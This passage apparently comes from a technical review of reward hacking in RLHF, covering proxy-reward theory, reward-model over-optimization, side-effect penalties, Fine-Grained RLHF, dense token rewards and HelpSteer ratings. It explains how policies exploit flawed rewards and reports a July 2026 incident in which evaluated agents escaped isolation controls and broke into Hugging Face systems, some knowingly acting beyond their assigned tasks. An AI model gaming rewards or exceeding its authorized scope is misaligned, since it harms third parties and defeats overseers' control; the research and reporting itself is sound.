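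Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a policy can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is again because expected totals are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. For each reward, one direction of change in those frequencies raises it fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behavior raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

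For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem, which claimed slightly too much, by requiring that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line. Training can adjust a language model's token probabilities almost continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one for RLHF. It also covers multidimensional rewards, because a weighted sum that includes every attribute is hackable if the weights are slightly off.

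But this definition counts nearly every proxy as hackable, so developers can't use it to identify the dangerous ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a workshop version of the same work, acknowledges that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Some reversals are irrelevant, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change. The paper also says that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid the problem so far. In an experiment it cites, researchers built deliberately flawed proxies for nine settings, and hacking occurred in five.

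*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if fully optimizing it produces a policy worse than the reference. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether training will make the model worse.

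### Over-optimization of learned reward models

A proxy can fail even when it omits no attribute, because a reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

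The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. In each formula, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance a policy can safely travel and the score at the peak. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

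Larger proxy models and more data both improved results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance and worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

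Random error in the proxy doesn't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 1 point above average, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For the gold score to fall, the noise must follow a different distribution or the proxy must make systematic errors that optimization exploits.

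The proxies in this experiment took whole answers as input, and their labels came from the same model that defined quality. So the fall doesn't come from a designer's incomplete list, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Separate reward models for accuracy and tone would each have their own learning errors, which a policy could exploit. The experiment also can't show how human judgments would have changed, because the gold model imitates people imperfectly.

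*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when developers train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for the effect of the amount of data.

### Agents outside their authorized scope in July 2026

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), causes included reward hacking, which training had reinforced in a related model run, and the agents' tendency to persist with tasks that seemed impossible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and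 collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that some took part despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze the very long transcripts. The incident illustrates how a policy can reach actions that its designers never listed. Neither report compares reward designs, so the incident doesn't test multidimensional rewards. A longer list of forbidden actions might not have been enough, since some agents recognized the problem and continued.

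### Making the agent uncertain about its reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. Alice chose a reward that produced good behavior in the places where she tested it. Their method, inverse reward design, makes this precise by assuming that the chance of her writing the weights $\tilde{w}$, when the weights she really wants are $w^*$, is

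$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the environment where she tested the robot, $\xi$ is a route the robot takes there under $\tilde{w}$, $\phi(\xi)$ measures features of the route such as how much grass it crosses, and $\beta$ reflects how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$. The test environment had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same routes. The robot therefore has no evidence about the weight on lava.

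A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can still drive through it. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for a square of lava equally likely, and crossing one square saves 4 points of travel time. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward drives through. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because crossing could lose it 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the method with this kind of risk-averse planning, and their robot avoided lava in small grid worlds, including some where the designer had built no lava detector.

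The same caution would keep the robot off harmless terrain that Alice forgot to mention, such as sand. The method also requires the robot to consider at least one reward close to the right one. The exact calculation is intractable, so the method uses approximations.

Uncertainty also helps when two sources of evidence conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe an assistant booking a flight for a user who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. Their method treats a range of intermediate trade-offs between price and flight time as possible, so the assistant has a reason to ask her before it buys. They found that every method they compared traded caution against usefulness, since an agent that gives weight to too many possible rewards has little reason to do anything.

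### Penalizing side effects and setting constraints

Another approach is to penalize the agent for changing things it wasn't asked to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent can hold every omitted attribute exactly constant, and the proxy values the included attributes correctly, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example with three units of effort, keeping $c$ at 2 leaves only one unit for $a$ and $b$. The best split is 0.5 each, which is where the model started. The rule prevents the disaster but also blocks the useful move to (1, 1, 1).

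It also requires the agent to protect attributes that no one has named. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt, tries to do so indirectly by checking whether an action would reduce the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

$Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward $r$ the agent can still obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase has an impact if one of the rewards $r$ depends on the vase being intact, even if the task reward doesn't. The original method multiplies this impact by a factor $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, so that it can begin an ambitious plan and pause for more information before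 an irreversible step. The result still depends on $\lambda$ and on which rewards the average includes. A harm that leaves the agent's own options intact may not be penalized.

The workshop version by Skalse and colleagues lists constrained reinforcement learning and quantilizers as possible alternatives to plain reward maximization. Constrained reinforcement learning sets limits, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers. Quantilizers pick at random from the better options of a trusted baseline instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A constraint protects firmly against a harm that someone has named and can measure, but not against other harms.

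In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert suggest using many objectives as checks on one another. For example, an agent that pursued human happiness by confining people would score poorly on autonomy. They favor combining the objectives with a function that counts losses more heavily than gains. Their argument depends on identifying all the objectives that matter, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also requires. They acknowledge that no one knows how to put the objectives on comparable scales, and that an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to disable some of them. A commenter saw another advantage in keeping the objectives separate, since people can then change how they are combined while the agent runs.

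### Stopping to update the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to interrupt optimization regularly, look at the state of the world, and either give the agent a new proxy or switch it off. The proxy should include the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value. In the example, extra effort on the three attributes adds value at rates of $1/a$, $1/b$ and $1/c$. At (0.5, 0.5, 2) the rates are 2, 2 and 0.5, so the proxy should omit accuracy. At (1, 1, 1) all three rates are 1, and optimization should stop because the same proxy becomes harmful if it stays in force past this point.

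The guarantee doesn't hold for every agent. An agent that destroyed a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy would do damage before anyone could react, so the best policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and that it doesn't interfere with their ability to change the proxy. Combining proxy updates with a ban on side effects gives a stronger result. If each new proxy covers the attributes that are most and least valuable at that moment, and the agent holds the rest constant, the world converges to the best possible state.

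In RLHF, the equivalent is to pause training, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, and fit a new reward model. This can catch problems that have appeared since the last round, but only if raters can see them. In the example, someone has to notice that accuracy, which the proxy doesn't measure, has become scarce.

### Learning a general sense of disapproval

People can recognize most bad actions without a list, because they can disapprove of something new when it resembles things they already object to. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on rewards for future AI systems, explains how a reward signal might work like this. A brain can have a built-in reaction to seeing a large spider, but no built-in detector for having reason to believe that one is nearby. If only the agent's behavior generalizes, it will eventually learn that closing its eyes stops the unpleasant signal. If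 the signal itself generalizes, from seeing the spider to thinking that it is there, closing its eyes doesn't help. The essay suggests that human social approval works similarly, since people feel pride or shame just from imagining how others would see them.

A reward model trained on broad judgments of acceptable behavior already generalizes in this sense, because it scores answers that no rater has seen. It might give a low score to an unlisted harm that resembles the ones raters rejected. But it is still a learned proxy, with the kind of errors Gao and colleagues measured. Those errors are likely to be largest for the unfamiliar actions that a list would also miss.

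The essay also argues that a reward based only on visible behavior penalizes lies only when it detects them, so training may teach the agent to avoid getting caught rather than to stop lying. The essay therefore favors rewards that also draw on what is happening inside the agent, and it describes human social instincts as working this way. The argument is conceptual, and the essay offers no tested design.

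## Fine-Grained RLHF, which marks errors by type and place

A rater who rejects an answer can often point to the bad sentence and explain what is wrong with it, but a preference pair records neither the place nor the problem. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark both and used the annotations to train policies. This was the first full test of a reward that is both dense and multidimensional. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each type of error, and each reward model scores the answer in segments sized to suit that error. The policies were GPT-2 large and T5-large, very old models with fewer than a billion parameters each, so the gains may differ in size on current models.

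### Three types of error

The main experiment is on question answering. Each prompt contains a question, often ambiguous, and passages that hold the answer. The policy has to answer the question and explain the background in a few sentences. Wu and colleagues built their data set, QA-Feedback, from an existing collection of such questions. They used 3,853 for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They trained T5-large to imitate human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to the other 2,853.

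| Type of error | Unit of text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 for each part |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 for each sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer | One score |

The units reflect how precisely people agree on where an error is. When two annotators marked the same 300 answers, they rarely marked exactly the same words as an error. But they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Some of that agreement is due to chance. For example, annotators marked 75% of all answers as incomplete, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time.

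The relevance and fact reward models are classifiers that predict "error" or "no error" for each unit. The fact model also takes the passages as input, to check the answer against them. Annotators looked for factual errors only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, so Wu and colleagues left sentences marked only as irrelevant out of the fact model's training data. During reinforcement learning, though, the fact model scores every sentence.

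Completeness is harder to label with a yes or no, so Wu and colleagues used comparisons. Annotators had corrected each faulty answer, and the team matched each part of the corrected answer to a sentence in the passages. A complete answer should draw on these sentences, so the team sampled four new answers to the same question and ranked them by the share of the sentences each one covered. They then trained the completeness model on 6,821 pairs of ranked answers with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

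### The reward at each token

Each reward model's score goes to the last token of the text it judges. The policy's reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

There are $K$ reward models. Reward model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and divides the answer into $L_k$ pieces. It gives piece $j$, which ends at token $T_j^k$, the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when token $t$ ends piece $j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term is the KL penalty, applied to each token, where $a_t$ is the token the policy chose and $s_t$ is the text before it.

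Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the question about cooked rice with two sentences: "Cooked rice keeps for three to four days in the refrigerator, and rice is the seed of a grass. Thorough reheating makes older rice safe." The first sentence is true, but its second half is irrelevant. The second sentence is relevant but false. The completeness model gives the answer 0.2. Without the KL penalty, the rewards are:

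| Text that ends at this token | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…in the refrigerator," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "…the seed of a grass." | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| "…makes older rice safe." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

Every other token gets 0. The total is 0.36, and a reward given only at the end would tell PPO no more than that.

PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the differences between the rewards from that token on and what the value model predicted, with less weight on later differences. Wu and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 per token, so a difference 20 tokens later counts for 36% as much as an immediate one. The penalty for the false sentence therefore falls mostly on that sentence, less on the text before it, and not at all on any text after it.

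The formula is still a weighted sum, so it has all the limits of one. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and kept one under which all three rewards rose during training.

### Detoxification as a test of density alone

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of reward density, because it has only one kind of error. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to lead to toxic text, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the final toxicity. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. If the toxicity rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first sentence and to 0.6 after the second, the sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, and the single final reward is 0.4.

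The sentence rewards add up to minus the final toxicity if empty text has a toxicity of 0. The two totals therefore differ by 1 for every answer, so both rewards rank complete answers in the same order. Apart from this constant, they differ only in when the policy receives the information.

For each prompt, Wu and colleagues took the toxicity score of the most toxic of four continuations, then averaged these scores over all prompts. The original GPT-2 scored 0.192, the policy trained with one final reward 0.130, and the policy trained with sentence rewards 0.081. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model and serves as a proxy for fluency, with lower values being better. It was 9.6 for the original GPT-2, 11.8 with one final reward, and 9.8 with sentence rewards.

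The two runs also differed in their KL penalty, which was 0.3 in the run with one final reward and 0.1 in the other. Wu and colleagues had searched the same range of settings for both and picked settings with similar perplexity. They found that a stronger penalty keeps perplexity lower but leaves more toxicity, so the difference in penalty may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the run with the stronger penalty still ended with worse perplexity, and a weaker penalty would have made its text even less fluent. A more serious limit is that Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score. The experiment shows that dense rewards lower Perspective's rating faster, but no person checked whether the text was less offensive.

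### Results in question answering

Marking errors and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes per question and cost about $1.65. In that time, an annotator either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers with one another, which gives six pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues chose their 15 annotators after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification task, and they note that ordinary users would give messier feedback.

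The relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly, and the fact model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. A reward model trained on overall preferences ranked only 57.2% of its pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge specific faults more consistently than overall quality.

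However, the four figures measure different tasks. About 68% of the labeled sentences in the fact model's training data had no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would get a similar score on data with the same mix. The completeness pairs come from a formula, which may be easier to learn than a person's overall judgment. The low figure for preferences, compared with 72.4% for the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues, also means that Fine-Grained RLHF was tested against a weak baseline.

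The same annotators then judged the trained policies on 200 test questions. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained one and was less irrelevant and repetitive. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more irrelevant and repetitive than before RLHF. The fine-grained policy was also more factual and complete than a T5-large trained on human-written answers to all 3,853 questions, although those answers cost far more to collect.

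The advantage was smaller when annotators compared the answers as a whole. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer 30.5% of the time and the preference-trained policy's 24.5%, and called the other 45% ties. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a gap that chance could easily produce (a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.3). The fine-grained reward clearly reduced the errors it targeted, but there is only weak evidence that people liked the answers better overall.

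In Wu and colleagues' automatic evaluation, the share of sentences without a factual error was 74.9% for the starting policy, 78.1% after training on preferences and 81.6% after fine-grained training. But these figures come from the same fact model that the fine-grained policy was trained to score well on. Given the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, the human verdicts are better evidence. ROUGE, an independent measure of word overlap with a human-written answer, was almost the same for preference training (49.8) and fine-grained training (49.9).

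The question-answering test doesn't show whether reward density or the separate error types mattered more, because the fine-grained policy had both and the preference-trained policy had neither. Training another policy with the same three scores, given only at the end of each response, would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Removing and reweighting the rewards

Wu and colleagues trained the policy again with each reward model left out in turn. They then scored the policies with all three reward models on the development questions:

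| Policy | Sentence parts judged free of irrelevance, repetition and incoherence | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

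Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the fact reward, it answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up. In both cases the unrewarded quality ended up worse than before RLHF, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would suggest when qualities compete. But completeness rose slightly even without its own reward, perhaps because the fact reward already encourages the policy to draw on the passages.

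The three rewards also compete when used together. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Changing only the relevance weight shifted the balance. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 made the average answer about a quarter shorter and increased the share of relevant sentence parts on the test questions from 51.3% to 63.7%, but the share of factual sentences dropped from 81.6% to 76.0%. At 0.2, answers were longer and 86.0% of sentences were factual, but only 42.5% of sentence parts were relevant. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to customize a policy for people who want short answers or detailed ones.

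The reward formula probably explains some of this behavior. It adds up scores rather than averaging them, so an extra sentence can raise the total. A true but irrelevant sentence with no commas gets −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for facts, a net gain of 0.2. The gain falls to 0.1 when the relevance weight is 0.4, and rises to 0.3 when the weight is 0.2 and to 0.5 when the relevance reward is removed. Copying a passage is a safe way to produce true sentences, and the answers grew longer as the relevance weight fell.

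### Spreading one score over the tokens

Fine-Grained RLHF needs new labels for every task, and someone has to decide which errors count and how large each unit of text should be. If the benefit comes from denser rewards, it takes less work to keep an ordinary reward model and divide its single score among the tokens.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with the reward model's attention weights. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens, and the weights show how much each token contributes to the combination. Their method, Attention Based Credit, takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces its score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them so that the weights on the answer's tokens add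 up to 1. If $R$ is the score of the whole answer and $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, the new reward is

$$\hat{r}_t = b\,\alpha_t R + (1-b)\,R\;\mathbb{1}(t = T)$$

where $T$ is the last token and $b$ sets how much of the score to spread. For a three-token answer with a score of 2, attention weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and $b = 0.5$, the rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. The reward model computes the attention weights anyway, so the method needs no extra labels and almost no extra computation.

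The rewards in the example still add up to 2. Because the total for each complete answer stays the same, the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one. Chan and colleagues prove this with a 1999 result on potential-based reward shaping, which shows that an agent's optimal behavior stays the same if each step's extra reward equals the change in some function of the agent's state. The sentence rewards in the detoxification test have the same form, where the function is the negative of the toxicity so far. In three tasks, including multi-turn dialogue, Chan and colleagues found that their method made training faster and more stable and sometimes led to a better policy.

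The guarantee also preserves any errors in the original score. If the reward model overrates friendly answers, spreading the reward across tokens won't make the best policy any less friendly. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. Suppose the rice answer with the false claim about reheating scores +2 because raters liked its tone. The false sentence then gets a positive reward, and a larger one if the reward model attended to it closely. PPO compares rewards with the value model's predictions, so a positive reward doesn't always make a token more likely, but nothing in the attention weights marks the sentence as bad.

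*SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance and instead uses Shapley values, from game theory. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that segment joins each possible combination of the others, so a segment that lowers the score can get a negative value. Calculating these values exactly takes a lot of computation, since ten segments form 1,024 combinations.

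### Reward models that predict their own final score

Another approach changes how the reward model learns. A standard reward model computes an output at every token, but training uses only the last one and the rest are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains the output at each token to predict what the final score will be, given the text so far. He calls this temporally coherent reward modeling and adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for each answer:

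$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \bar{r}_k\big)^2 \;+\; 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \bar{r}_K\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score. A bar means that training treats the value as a fixed target and adjusts only the other value. The first term pulls each output toward the next one, and the second pulls each output toward the final score. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if half the answers with a given beginning score 3 and half score 1, the best output for that beginning is 2.

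A sentence's contribution is then the change in the predicted score from the start of the sentence to its end. If the score drops from 1.5 to 0.4, the sentence contributed −1.1. A bad sentence in a good answer can therefore get a negative share, which attention weights can't provide. In one example, a model listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The predicted score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered as the model got the following numbers right.

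Nikulkov, of Meta, tested the method on about 80,000 preference pairs. To check whether the intermediate outputs were informative, he had reward models choose the better of two answers from the first half of each. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed (93.5% and 93.6%). The gain on half answers was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

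Labels for individual steps still seem to help a lot. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in step-by-step math solutions, Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9, and Attention Based Credit with a model of the same size scored 24.7. A reward model trained with step labels scored 78.3, though it also had 72 billion parameters.

The new reward model saves memory and time in reinforcement learning because it can double as PPO's value model. Both models predict the final score from a partial answer. Using one frozen model for both jobs cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a variant that trained a small add-on for the value predictions, an LLM judge preferred the resulting policy's answers 33.7% of the time and an ordinary PPO policy's answers 34.3% of the time. The reward in these runs still came only from the last token, so they don't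 test the token-level scores as dense rewards, which Nikulkov leaves for future work.

A prediction of the final score depends on how the policy usually continues, so it isn't quite a judgment of the text so far. Nikulkov also found that the outputs match the true averages only approximately. Because the preference labels are ambiguous, a drop in the middle of an answer could mean an error, a rude phrase or a sign that the answer will run too long.

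### Sentence scores for several aspects

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gets its labels from a language model, GPT-4o, which rated every sentence in each pair of answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Each aspect had a separate prompt so that one rating wouldn't influence another.

They use these ratings in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO treats the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ as a score for answer $y$ and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to it, so that training makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. 2D-DPO applies the loss to pairs of sentences:

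$$-\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, r_{w,k} \log\frac{\pi(y_{w,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,k})} - \beta\, r_{l,k} \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,k})}\right)$$

The sentences $y_{w,k}$ are the highest-rated ones in the winning answer, and $y_{l,k}$ are the lowest-rated ones in the losing answer. $N$ is the number of sentences in whichever answer has fewer, and all probabilities are conditional on the preceding text. The labels rate each sentence on five aspects, but training uses only a weighted average of those ratings. This average, $r_{w,k}$ or $r_{l,k}$, controls how strongly the sentence affects the update.

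Li and colleagues tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Their results include a version that rates sentences only on helpfulness:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | Sentence scores, five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 25.1% | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
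| Llama-3-8B with no preference training | 3.0% | 3.7% | not reported | 6.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points for the first two models, so the differences between DPO and the sentence-level methods could be due to chance. Going from one aspect to five added at most half a point. The third model's gain is well outside its interval of about 1 point. Results on two other benchmarks showed the same trend, and the answers didn't become noticeably longer.

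Part of that gain may come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model that supplied many detailed ratings for 2D-DPO's training, while ordinary DPO learned only which answer won. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is from the same company and may also share some of GPT-4o's biases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of about this size and didn't check whether training harmed the models' general abilities.

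### Step rewards in mathematics and new ways to hack

Dense rewards have been studied most in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward is based only on the final answer. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), step labels usually come from people, automated judges, or letting a model finish the solution many times from a given step. Work with PRM800K, an early data set of human step labels, showed that such labels could improve mathematical reasoning.

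*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared rewards for steps and for final answers on grade-school word problems, using a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as the policy. For the step reward, a program checked each calculation against a reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. The policy trained with this reward solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% for the one trained with the final-answer reward. Since the step checks were combined into one number for the whole solution, the gain comes from checking more of the solution, not from rewarding the policy at more points within it.

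On a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of solutions from the policy trained with step rewards were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% from the policy trained with final-answer rewards. The step-reward solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, despite a penalty for exceeding 1.5 times the reference number of steps. With a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% final-answer reward, 60% of solutions were sound and the policy solved 61.1% of the full test set. With 10% step reward and 90% final-answer reward, it solved only 49.3%, less than with either reward alone.

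Opinions differ on whether dense rewards are easier to hack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process rewards easier to hack if developers specify them badly. The answer depends on what the outcome reward is. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a reliable check of a final answer is hard to fool, whereas a process reward model is learned and has biases and errors. In RLHF for open-ended questions, the outcome reward is also a learned model, so it lacks the advantage of a reliable check. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single final reward can increase the risk of hacking. When the value model is inaccurate, one final reward pushes almost all tokens in the same direction, and a few patterns that strongly affect the reward model can dominate training.

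Attention Based Credit and the detoxification rewards keep the ranking of complete answers, so they add no new optimum for the policy to exploit. Rewards that are summed over steps or sentences change the ranking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that this summing is a main cause of hacking with process reward models, and that valuing a solution by its worst remaining step reduces the problem. For example, a solution with three steps that score 0.9 each has a sum of 2.7, while one with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 each has a sum of 5. If each solution is scored by its worst step, the shorter one wins, 0.9 to 0.5. Fine-Grained RLHF also sums its rewards, so true but irrelevant sentences can raise the total.

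Palandye and colleagues note that most work on mathematics with automatically checkable rewards still uses only the final answer. Several recent methods combine process rewards with this final check. *VeriGate* tries to do so while keeping the reliability of the check. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses fluent but wrong solutions that collect bonuses for their steps. Its method subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions to a problem from each of their scores. If two wrong solutions have step scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their bonuses become +0.2 and −0.2. The bonuses for wrong solutions sum to zero, but the policy still learns which one came closer.

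## HelpSteer, which has people rate each attribute

Fine-Grained RLHF and 2D-DPO both assume that scores for different qualities carry different information. This assumption may not hold when people supply the scores, because a rater who dislikes an answer may mark it down on every scale. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets can be used to check this, since they contain human ratings of each answer on five attributes.

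### Five ratings for each answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried that a reward model trained on preference pairs may learn to favor length itself, because longer answers often win. They asked people to rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall.
- Correctness: whether it includes all the relevant facts and contains no errors.
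- Coherence: whether it is clear and consistent.
- Complexity: whether anyone could have written it or only an expert.
- Verbosity: how much detail it includes.

A higher rating isn't necessarily better for complexity and verbosity. About 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 answers, all from one 43-billion-parameter model. One person rated each answer, without comparing it to the others.

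Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, rated fewer answers but took more care over each. They collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, nearly all from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The answers came from several generations of NVIDIA models, from Mixtral (an open model by another company) and from human writers. At least three raters, from a pool of about 1,000, scored each answer, and two more joined when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In total, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all ratings.

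They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 at the start to 0.71 after they clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, and to 0.79 after the last filter. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43. Part of the rise is automatic, because keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement even if nobody rates more carefully.

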